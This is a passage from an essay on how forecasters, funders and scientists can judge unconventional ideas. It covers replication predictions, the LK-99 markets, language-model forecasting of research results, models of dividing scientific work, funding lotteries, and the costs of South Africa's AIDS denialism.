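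Forecasters may not need much expertise to predict which findings will replicate. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports that 233 people without a doctorate in psychology were right about 27 findings 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of the time when they were told how strong the original evidence was. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated the chance of replication from only the original p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect). Their estimates used far less information than prediction markets but had a lower average squared error. This method could not have been used to judge Chladni's book in 1794, because the book had no p-value.

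Automated methods have a mixed record. *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's systems could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran an open competition. None of the ten teams beat a score of 0.25 in the first round, but all fifteen did in the second. In the third, which used 41 claims about health behaviour, only eight of fifteen beat that score.

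### The LK-99 markets

Prediction markets did worse on LK-99. At the end of July 2023, Scott Alexander noted in *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that two large markets gave almost the same probability of a successful replication, which he took as a sign that the markets were working. A third site, Metaculus, gave a much lower figure, probably because it asked whether the first replication attempt would succeed, while the others asked whether any would.

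The probability on Manifold peaked in the 40s, and Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, also reached the 40s or 50s. By 28 August the markets had dropped to between 5 and 10 per cent. Manifold's main question, which had about 6,600 traders, closed as "no" in January 2025.

In *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander changed his mind about the markets, arguing that they had followed media excitement while the best physicists he knew had been very sceptical. The largest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from well-known forecasters, while people with no such record placed the largest bets for it. Alexander had also bet against it, but less than he wanted on Kalshi because the money took too long to arrive.

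One failure can't prove that 45 per cent was too high, since events with a 45 per cent chance fail to happen more often than not. Alexander's bet is fairly good evidence that it was, because he made it before he knew the result. The physicists and traders he mentions are weaker evidence, because he chose which ones to mention afterwards. The low base rate also suggests that the price was too high. The agreement between the two markets was poor evidence of accuracy, because traders on both were reading the same news.

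In theory, informed traders should correct such a price. Someone who thought LK-99 had a 5 per cent chance could pay about 55 cents to bet against it and expect to get back 95 cents on average. Too few people did so while the excitement lasted. Others bet for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. One Manifold trader who was still betting on LK-99 near the end said he was "trying to will this into reality".

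### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have also tested whether AI language models can predict results, since asking a model is much cheaper than running a market. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well specialists and a model could predict which of two ideas for an AI method would do better on standard tests. Panels of five specialists, deciding by majority vote, picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs. A model that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, picked it in 29. The difference of seven pairs could be partly luck. The model was right 77 per cent of the time on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but the specialists didn't attempt the full set.

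Models without the special training did no better than chance. Newer ones do better, but training still helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a small model trained on such comparisons was right 77.1 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 without that training was right 61.1 per cent of the time. The trained models presumably learn which sorts of method have tended to win. This is a sensible use of base rates, but it may work poorly for an idea unlike any before it. On a set of unpublished ideas, Wen's system was right 63.6 per cent of the time.

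Laboratory results are harder to predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) put 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology to models and human experts. The models got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and the experts about 20 per cent. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right on about 5 per cent of the outcomes they considered least predictable without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent of those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however predictable they rated the outcome.

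Those models are now several generations old. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, asked newer ones to rank sets of experiments by their results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0. The best model scored 0.478 on the public tasks. The team had chosen many of these tasks partly because they were hard, and had no human scores to compare with the models'. The models' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so they shared many errors. Averaging several models would therefore help less than averaging independent forecasters.

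Newer models have estimated their own uncertainty better in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of trials and compared their forecasts with the results. The newest model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, against 0.082 for predicting the average effect in other papers. The range the models gave for each effect was wider when the effect proved harder to predict. Vivalt did not test human forecasters on the same questions.

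In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on general questions about future events, several AI systems were statistically tied with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem.

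### Theories that take decades

Nearly all these tests concern ordinary findings that researchers could check within a few years. About half the findings in the replication projects held up, and few challenged the foundations of a field. Forecasting such results well is weak evidence that the same people or models could have predicted in 1926 that continental drift would prove correct.

The little evidence about longer periods comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both tasks are quite different from judging whether a scientific theory is true.

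A forecasting question about a theory also needs a test that will happen before the question closes. Suppose someone had asked in 1926 whether most geologists would accept continental drift within 10, 20 or 30 years. The correct answer was "no" for all three periods, so a forecaster who dismissed the theory would have earned an excellent score each time. The question measures when scientists will be convinced, which can be long after a theory is proposed.

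Forecasters can instead ask about a result that is due sooner. After the Danish survey measured the longitude of its pillar in west Greenland in 1927, forecasters could have asked whether a second measurement within ten years would show Greenland moving by twenty metres a year. The correct answer was again "no", but it counted only against the speed Wegener had proposed. They could have asked a much better question from 1963, when geologists worked out that spreading sea floor should have symmetrical magnetic stripes. Forecasters can ask few useful questions about an idea until somebody derives such a prediction from it.

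### People who have been right before

If nobody can evaluate a theory in time, people can try to judge how reliable its supporters are. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Contrarian Excuses* that people who reject standard views are less accurate on average and should admit it. If they want outsiders to believe them more than usual, they should point to "strong outside indicators", which are signs outsiders can check that distinguish the dissenters who tend to be right.

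Hanson rejects several arguments that dissenters offer in place of these indicators. Dissenters say that experts are biased, but dissenters have biases too. They say their arguments are more detailed than their critics', but supporters of an idea nearly always write more about it. They also say that few people who have studied the evidence closely disagree with them, which proves little because critics usually lose patience long before supporters do.

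In *Best Case Contrarians*, Hanson says the dissenters with the best excuse are those who see that a whole group is stuck in a bad habit because each member has to please the others, and who have little invested in that habit, often because they are young. This is plausible, but a person can also have little invested in a field because they know nothing about it. Hanson also asks for outside indicators, which is fair, but dissenters can't easily provide them because nobody seems to have measured which ones work.

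The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that outside indicators will work well and prefers to examine the arguments. For people who can't do that, *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* proposes a large poll. Researchers would list many unconventional views, ask ten thousand educated people about them, and pick out the respondents who were right about a few questions whose answers are certain. They would then see what this group thought about the open questions. If the group was unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, Yudkowsky would look into it more deeply.

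The method depends on those few questions, which Yudkowsky calls anchors. One is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. He regards it as certainly correct, but many physicists reject it. One reader objected that someone who can't follow the mathematics should give weight to that disagreement. If an anchor is wrong, the poll will pick out people who share Yudkowsky's mistake. He acknowledges that adding more anchors makes a wrong one more likely, and that his anchors have more in common with one another than with subjects such as diet. No one seems to have run the poll.

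Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that people who are right about one controversy are more likely to be right about others. Alexander calls this possible trait a general factor of correctness, and is interested in it but unsure it exists. People who accept every expert consensus would score well without special insight, so only disagreements with experts should count. A correlation might also reflect intelligence or education. Or it might arise because people who believe in Bigfoot are wrong about many things, in which case it wouldn't help identify people who are unusually good at judging controversies.

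The best reply to Alexander's doubts comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which asked a few thousand volunteers to predict events in international affairs. The same small group kept doing better than the rest, often without specialist knowledge. But Alexander wanted to know whether these people could also predict markets, sports or what the next space probe would find.

A short track record can also mislead. If 1,000 people each back three unconventional claims, and each claim has an independent 10 per cent chance of being true, one person on average will be right all three times by luck. A true belief can also be badly supported. Aristotle thought there was land in the far south, mostly for theoretical reasons. In 1814 the navigator Matthew Flinders saw "no probability" of another large southern continent, after explorers had searched for one without finding it. Aristotle was right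 about Antarctica, but Flinders had better evidence, so judging them only by their answers would favour the less reliable method.

### How a novice can choose between experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed a more common version of the problem, in which two experts disagree and a novice who can't judge the subject has to decide which to believe. This is close to Socrates' question about the doctor and the quack. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence the novice could use, and the table applies them to Wegener.

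| What the novice can look at | Wegener in 1926 |
|---|---|
| How well each side answers the other's arguments | Mixed. He had a good objection to sunken continents, but tidal forces were far too weak |
| How many other experts agree | Most American geologists did not, while Europeans were divided |
| Credentials and other experts' opinions of the person | He was a respected scientist, but in meteorology |
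| Interests and biases | At least one leading critic was defending his own father's theory |
| Track record | None in geology |

Goldman warns that counting experts can mislead a novice. If a hundred followers believe whatever their leader says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the leader's opinion. A novice should give more weight to experts who reached their view at least partly independently. He also notes that a novice may mistake a quick, confident debater for one with better arguments.

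He thinks track records are especially useful because a novice can sometimes check them directly. Someone who knows no astronomy can't assess the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether it happens. An expert whose predictions are repeatedly right probably knows something about the subject, even if the novice can't follow the reasoning.

Goldman's advice works better for disputes within an established subject than for a new and unconventional theory. The number of experts who agree with the theory and experts' opinions of its proposer mostly reflect what the field already believes, and the theory has no track record yet. Semmelweis is a partial exception, because by 1848 a hospital administrator with no medical training could have compared the two clinics' death rates. Velikovsky had an apparent track record too, but a novice would have needed some physics to see how little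 it supported his theory.

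## Choosing what to investigate before knowing what to believe

Goldman's novice has to decide which expert to believe. Scientists and their funders often have to decide instead whether an idea deserves some time and money. They can reasonably spend both on an idea they think is probably wrong.

### Acceptance and pursuit

In 1977, Larry Laudan distinguished between *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as true or at least as the best account available, and *pursuing* it, which means working on it, for example by making it more precise or testing its consequences. He used the distinction to address what philosophers call the *problem of innovation*. A new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than the established one. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could gather enough support to replace it, so science would seem to advance only when some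 scientists acted unreasonably. Laudan answered that scientists can have good reasons to pursue a theory they have no good reason to accept.

His example was John Dalton's theory that each chemical element consists of atoms with their own weight. As Fischer recounts, chemists already had a theory of "elective affinities", which held that each element bonds more readily with some elements than with others. That theory had a century of support, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton's theory implied that elements combine in definite ratios, which chemists could measure. A chemist of the time could sensibly have believed in affinities while weighing compounds to find the relative weights of atoms.

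Scientists can also accept a result that leaves them little to do. When the mathematician David Hilbert solved the main problems in invariant theory, he more or less ended research on the subject, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure opened a new field. Someone can work on two incompatible theories in the same week, though nobody can consistently believe both.

Scientists need reasons for working on a theory that differ from their reasons for thinking it true. If they used the same criteria for both, the established theory would rank above a new one every time, even if they set a lower standard for working on a theory than for accepting it.

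### What a small chance is worth

One such reason is that testing the idea may cost little compared with what a success would be worth. Fischer expresses the value of a research project as its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost. For example, confirming a correct idea might be worth $1 million, while a test costs $10,000.

| Chance that the idea is correct | Expected gain | Cost of the test | Balance |
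|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $10,000 | +$10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | −$9,000 |

The test is worth running if the idea has more than a 1 per cent chance of being correct. A scientist who puts the chance at 2 per cent therefore has reason to run it, even though she is 98 per cent sure that the idea is wrong.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, which narrows the margin. Suppose the $10,000 test passes 80 per cent of correct ideas and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and that any idea that passes gets a $50,000 trial that always gives the right answer. Testing an idea with a 2 per cent chance of being correct would then bring in $16,000 on average and cost $13,250, so it is still just worthwhile. Going straight to the trial would lose $30,000 on average, but an idea that has passed the cheap test has about a 25 per cent chance of being correct, which makes the trial well worth its price.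 An idea with a 0.1 per cent chance would lose about $11,700 on average even if the cheap test came first.

These results depend heavily on the payoff. If a correct idea were worth $100 million, a 0.1 per cent chance that it was correct would easily justify the test. But the proposer usually estimates the payoff, and the proposals that conflict most with established knowledge, such as perpetual-motion machines, also tend to promise the most. A funder who takes these estimates at face value will end up paying to test such proposals.

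The calculation should also include what people would learn from a negative result. Before physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, they had strong theoretical reasons to think it would reveal either the Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon, so they would learn something important even if they didn't find the Higgs. Physicists learn nothing when a perpetual-motion machine fails, because they already expected it to fail.

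Fischer warns that nobody can really measure knowledge in dollars, and in basic research people may not know the possible outcomes. The formula is most useful for easy comparisons, such as between two projects with the same expected gain but different costs.

### Signs of promise

A funder still has to judge which ideas are promising. Laudan thought it was always rational to pursue a line of research that was solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it had solved fewer in total. This explains why researchers move into a growing field, where many easy problems remain. But it can't explain why anyone started the field, because a new idea hasn't solved any problems yet.

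A field's rate of progress also depends on how many people work in it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity. After a productive first decade, the subject stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived strongly. A physicist who followed Laudan's rule in 1940 would not have worked on it. Geologists could have used the same rule to justify ignoring continental drift.

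Ernan McMullin distinguished in 1976 between a theory's *proven fertility*, meaning what scientists have already achieved with it, and its *untested fertility*, meaning its capacity to lead to new results. A new idea has only untested fertility, and McMullin said little about how to recognise it.

In 1992, Laurie Anne Whitt tried to identify signs that a theory is worth investigating before there is enough evidence to believe it. She kept the signs that come from a theory's history, such as whether researchers have refined its concepts and extended it to new problems. She added two that are visible earlier, good analogies and a workable experimental strategy. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the Solar System, with light electrons circling a small, heavy nucleus. This was a good analogy because physicists understood the Solar System well, could match its parts to the atom's, and still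 had quantities to work out. John Dalton's experimental strategy was to assume that compounds are as simple as possible. The assumption was wrong for water, which he took to contain one atom each of hydrogen and oxygen, but it let him start estimating atomic weights.

The philosopher Will Fleisher points out that an analogy can speed up research whether or not the theory is true. A good analogy is therefore a reason to do an experiment, but hardly any reason to believe the theory. Blondlot's N-rays, for example, had an excellent analogy in X-rays. This doesn't count against Whitt, because N-rays probably did deserve a quick test in 1903.

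Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer compare a new theory to a painter's sketch, which isn't as good as a finished painting but may show that the painting will be good. They look for *potential coherence*, which a theory has if scientists could plausibly make it consistent, connect its claims closely to one another and to other fields, and use it to explain things that its rivals explain badly. They also ask whether the theory comes with a plan for dealing with its problems. Šešelja and Erik Weber applied these standards to Wegener. His single claim that continents move could explain both the matching fossils and the matching coastlines, and it was connected to physics and seismology. They conclude that continental drift was worth pursuing in the early twentieth century, whether or not geologists should have believed it.

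That conclusion seems right, but "potential" can cover too much. Velikovsky also explained a great many things with one claim, and he connected astronomy with ancient history. He does badly on consistency, since his planets moved in ways that physicists thought impossible, but many geophysicists said much the same about Wegener's continents. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to judge which conflicts with physics are likely to be resolved. Judging ideas by their coherence can also be circular. Fischer describes how particle physicists took a principle called naturalness as a reason to work on the theory of supersymmetry, and then took the fit between the two as further encouragement. The collider has found no sign of supersymmetry.

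Duerr and Fischer combine most of these signs in one account. They treat a theory's prospects of being accurate, unifying and explanatory as benefits, and use simplicity and familiarity as rough guides to how much effort it will take. A competent evaluator then weighs the benefits against the effort, and should do so the same way in other cases. Competent evaluators can still disagree, partly because a word like "simple" has several meanings. Copernicus's model explained the planets' general motions more simply than the Earth-centred model did, but astronomers found it about as hard to calculate with. The account sensibly describes how a good scientist thinks, but it won't help an outsider much, because only a specialist can estimate a theory's prospects.

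### Promising experiments

Even the most elegant theory may not be worth much effort if nobody can test it. With current technology, physicists would need an accelerator about ten million kilometres in size to reach the energies at which they expect gravity to matter in particle collisions. In *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, King (2025) argues that particle physicists now have good reason to work on models that are complicated, narrow and contrived. Decades of work on elegant theories have produced no new particles beyond the Higgs boson, and no bigger accelerator will be ready for a long time. So physicists look for ideas that are either radically new or easy to test with the equipment they have. King concludes that what makes a theory promising varies with the experiments available.

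Fischer judges experiments separately from theories. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (2025) he weighs what an experiment could teach, how likely it is to succeed and whether anyone can carry it out. His later book adds that a good experiment gives a clear signal and precise results, needs few doubtful assumptions to interpret, and can detect a range of outcomes. It costs less if it is simple and uses existing skills and equipment.

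The theory that birds have a magnetic sense had hardly changed in a century when Wiltschko and Merkel found a cheap way to test it. For a funder considering an unconventional proposal, such a test is probably a better sign than the theory's elegance.

Fischer admits that even experts misjudge experiments. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found a persistent noise in their radio antenna and suspected the pigeons living in it. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. They had not been using the antenna to look for it.

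### Shaw's doubts about ranking

The philosopher Jamie Shaw thinks that proposals for long-term research can't be ranked by promise at all. People judge a proposal's promise by what they know now, but research changes what people know. For example, the philosopher Derek Turner predicted that nobody would ever find out what colour the dinosaurs were, but researchers then discovered that fossils can preserve tiny pigment-bearing structures. Futures of Science's *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022) lists seven criteria of promise that Shaw collected from other philosophers, and quotes his argument that any of them "may be self-defeating", because the research might overturn the knowledge the criterion is based on.

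Shaw concludes that funders of what he calls "luxury science", which has no deadline, should treat all proposals as equally likely to lead to success. He makes an exception for "urgent science", such as the search for a vaccine during a pandemic.

Shaw's evidence comes from *predictive-validity studies*, which compare reviewers' scores for proposals with how the work turned out, usually measured by citations. He reads a few dozen of these studies as showing that reviewers predict success fairly well for up to five years and very badly after that. LSE's *Fundable but not funded* (2016) cites two studies in which reviewers could not rank grant applications by their eventual output, and adds that applicants' publication records have predicted it better. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, by contrast, finds that reviewers predict impact substantially better than chance, especially for the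 most successful papers, though their scores leave much of the variation in impact unexplained.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can usually track only funded projects, so they are comparing proposals that reviewers had already judged to be good. Height does little to predict which professional basketball players score most, but it helps a great deal in becoming a professional. Similarly, small differences in score among funded proposals may not predict which will matter in twenty years, but reviewers may still be right to reject a perpetual-motion machine. The studies therefore support a weaker principle than Shaw's, that funders shouldn't put much trust in fine distinctions among credible long-term projects.

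Fischer replies to Shaw that luxury science has deadlines too. If a project produces nothing for years, researchers leave and nobody trains successors, so its results may be lost for good instead of delayed. Particle physicists worry that this will happen in their field if no machine follows the Large Hadron Collider. This is a fair reason for funders to choose carefully, but it doesn't show that they can choose well.

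### Dividing the work

A scientific community can hedge by working on several ideas when nobody can be sure which is best. The philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled this in 1990. Suppose ten scientists can work on two approaches to a problem, only one of which can be right. The favourite succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if n scientists work on it, and the rival with probability 0.2(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if n work on that instead. Each additional scientist raises an approach's chance of success by half as much as the one before.

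| Workers on the favourite | Workers on the rival | Chance that one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.748 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.775 |

The best split is six scientists on the favourite and four on the rival, even if all ten agree that the favourite is three times as likely to be right. The tenth scientist on the favourite would add only about 0.0006 to the probability of success, while the first on the rival would add 0.1.

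If each scientist works on the approach that is most likely to be true, all ten will choose the favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* explains that in Kitcher's model, scientists who care about things other than truth may end up dividing the work in the best way. Suppose, in the example, that everyone working on the successful approach shares the credit equally. Each of ten people on the favourite can expect 0.06 of the credit, while a lone worker on the rival can expect 0.1, so somebody will switch. A second person will also gain by switching, but a third won't. The ambitious scientists therefore settle with eight on the favourite and two on the rival, which isn't ideal but is far better than all ten on the favourite. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, scientists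 who dislike risk can have a similar effect, because it is rational for each of them to split their time between approaches.

How much this helps unconventional ideas depends on their chances of success. If the rival had a maximum chance of 2 per cent instead of 20, the best split would still give it three of the ten workers, but only because this model assumes one person can reach half the maximum chance. If its maximum chance were 0.1 per cent, all ten should work on the favourite. There is also usually more than one rival, and a field with a thousand unconventional proposals can't spare anyone for most of them.

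Shaw objects that models like Kitcher's assume too much about what future research will contain. Nobody can know the 0.6 and the 0.2 in advance. But splitting the work is still better even if those numbers are quite far off, since assigning anywhere from four to six workers to the favourite is better than assigning ten.

### Sharing results more slowly

Scientists also influence one another's choices by sharing results, and Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 and 2010 that this can go wrong. In his model, doctors choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round, every doctor uses whichever treatment looks better to them, then uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

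If the new treatment by chance does badly in a few early trials and everyone hears about it, everyone goes back to the old treatment. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman's real example was Palmer's negative study of stomach bacteria. When Zollman arranged the doctors in a ring, so that each heard from only two neighbours, bad results spread slowly and some doctors kept testing the new treatment long enough for its advantage to show. The ring took longer to agree than a group in which everyone heard everything, but it was right more often.

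Stubbornness can protect a correct minority in the same way, because a few bad results won't change the minds of doctors who start with strong opinions. But Zollman found that a group of stubborn doctors who also communicate poorly does worse, because it takes far too long to learn anything.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 with many settings. They found that slower sharing helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the treatments are nearly equal, each trial is small and there are few doctors. If the old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one 51 per cent, a trial of the new one on 1,000 patients has about a one in four chance of curing fewer than half. If the new one cures 55 per cent, the chance is less than one in a thousand. With that larger difference, misleading results are too rare to fool the whole group, so the doctors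 may as well share everything and learn faster. Šešelja recommends comparing whole classes of models before drawing lessons from the claim that too much interaction harms science.

The usual version of the model also assumes that the new treatment is better. Most unconventional proposals are wrong, so slower sharing would mainly keep people working on mistakes for longer. Slower sharing would have been a poor policy for LK-99, but it might have helped the few laboratories looking for a magnetic sense in birds, where the effect on each bird was small and the early failures were misleading.

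### Lotteries and reserved money

Some funders have tried to protect unusual ideas by leaving part of the decision to chance rather than to reviewers. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) describes three such schemes, all meant to encourage new scientific ideas. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began its Explorer Grants in 2013. The other two, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants in Germany and a New Zealand programme called Seed Projects, changed their selection methods in 2017. Funders in Canada, Switzerland, Austria and the United Kingdom have also used lotteries.

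These are mostly *partial lotteries*, in which reviewers sort the applications and the funder chooses among some of them at random. In the German scheme, reviewers chose 15 to 20 projects directly from more than 300 applications, and others went into a draw.

A partial lottery helps an unconventional proposal only if reviewers shortlist it. Suppose a funder has 20 grants and 300 applications, 10 of them unconventional. If reviewers first cut the list to 100 and keep only one of the ten, the funder will support an unconventional project about once every five rounds. Drawing from all 300 would support about two every three rounds. This is roughly why Shaw wants full lotteries for luxury science, with only basic checks beforehand. But if reviewers are even modestly good at recognising sound unconventional work, shortlisting could produce more correct ideas per grant.

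A full lottery would also attract more entries. The Wolfskehl prize drew a great many, even though entrants had to write a proof. A funder could limit applications to established institutions, but that would have excluded many of the successful outsiders Gradowski studied.

Another approach is to reserve money for risky research and let reviewers award it. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* argues that the existing American programmes are too small to matter, and that there is no evidence yet that they fund different projects from ordinary programmes. The group campaigns for more such funding, so it has no obvious motive to play down the programmes' success.

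None of this shows whether lotteries or reserved funds find more correct unconventional ideas. Comparing lottery winners with losers can't show it either, because that measures only what a grant does for a researcher. To find out, a funder would have to randomly assign whole batches of applications to either reviewers or a lottery, then follow the projects for much longer than five years. Since so few unconventional ideas are correct, even a large trial might find no more than one or two correct ones.

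### Gradowski's case for tolerance

Gradowski thinks that scientists should tolerate even the wildest fringe theories, which sounds less demanding than funding them. At a minimum, tolerating a theory means not interfering with people who want to investigate it. She says it doesn't require believing the theory.

Gradowski argues mainly from history that hostility to unconventional ideas delays important research. Specialists dismissed the Golgi body, a structure inside cells, as an effect of bad staining for more than half a century, until the electron microscope showed it was real. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper arguing that parts of complex cells were once independent bacteria, an idea biologists now accept. But her examples are all ideas that proved correct, and some of the delay had other causes, since even tolerant biologists would have needed the electron microscope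 to confirm that the Golgi body existed.

She expects critics to say that tolerance would waste resources, and replies that independent researchers usually pay for fringe work themselves, while mainstream teams already waste money repeating one another's unpublished failures. This is a good defence of not interfering, but she also wants scientists to work out the most charitable version of a fringe theory, as a matter of due diligence, when its supporters haven't provided one. That would take a great deal of time. At one a day, a mathematician would have needed more than two working years just to read the first year's entries for the Wolfskehl prize.

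Gradowski also argues that silencing people damages public trust more than taking fringe theories seriously would. She thinks governments will be more likely to base policy on well-established views when respected scientists describe a fringe theory as still under construction. She is probably right that conspicuous silencing backfires, but her claim about governments is harder to defend, and she mentions the most difficult case for it.

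### AIDS policy in South Africa

Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in 1999, when the country had one of the world's worst AIDS epidemics. He doubted that HIV alone could explain it. In 2000 he set up an advisory panel that included both mainstream scientists and people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. The best known of the deniers was Peter Duesberg, an American specialist in the family of viruses that includes HIV. He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and some of the medicines used to treat HIV. Duesberg had the kind of expertise that Graham recommends looking for.

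By then the evidence against Duesberg was very strong. In a trial published in 1994, the antiviral drug zidovudine had cut HIV transmission from mother to child by about two-thirds, and drug combinations had sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries since 1996. Mbeki's government still limited the use of these drugs in public hospitals. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to make the antiviral nevirapine available to pregnant women with HIV, and public clinics began general treatment only in 2004.

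In 2008, the economist Nicoli Nattrass estimated how many deaths could have been prevented by comparing the country with the Western Cape, a province that had defied the national policy. She calculated that providing the drugs nationwide at the Western Cape's rate could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly poorer provinces could have set up clinics, but even a fraction of that many deaths would be a disaster.

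Gradowski acknowledges these deaths as a cost of tolerance. She also concedes that tolerating a theory may lead people to believe it, and gives Mbeki as an example. Her distinction between tolerance and belief is still useful, but it leaves out acting on a theory. The deaths came from withholding treatment, and Duesberg could argue his case and study cells in a laboratory without stopping anyone from getting medicine.

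The two decisions need very different levels of confidence. In the earlier example, a $10,000 test was worth running if the idea had more than a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Suppose that treating 100 patients would prevent 50 deaths if HIV causes AIDS. If it doesn't, treatment would have no benefit and would cause 10 deaths from side effects. Withholding treatment would then save lives on average only if the chance that Duesberg was right exceeded 83 per cent. A government that thought he had a 5 per cent chance of being right could have paid for some of his experiments, but should still have handed out the drugs.

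The danger of acting on an unproven idea depends on how much harm the action would do if the idea were false. Washing hands in a chlorine solution, for example, would have done little harm even if Semmelweis had been wrong.

Research can also cause harm directly. By 2000, a trial that left some patients with AIDS untreated to test Duesberg's theory would have killed people. The philosophers Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa propose judging research partly by prohibitions, such as a rule against experiments that cause needless suffering, which would exclude that trial however interesting its result. Asking for more research can do the same harm if treatment has to wait for the answer. For a patient who needed the drugs in 2000, waiting for Mbeki's panel had the same effect as being refused them, even if Mbeki could say he was only keeping a question open.
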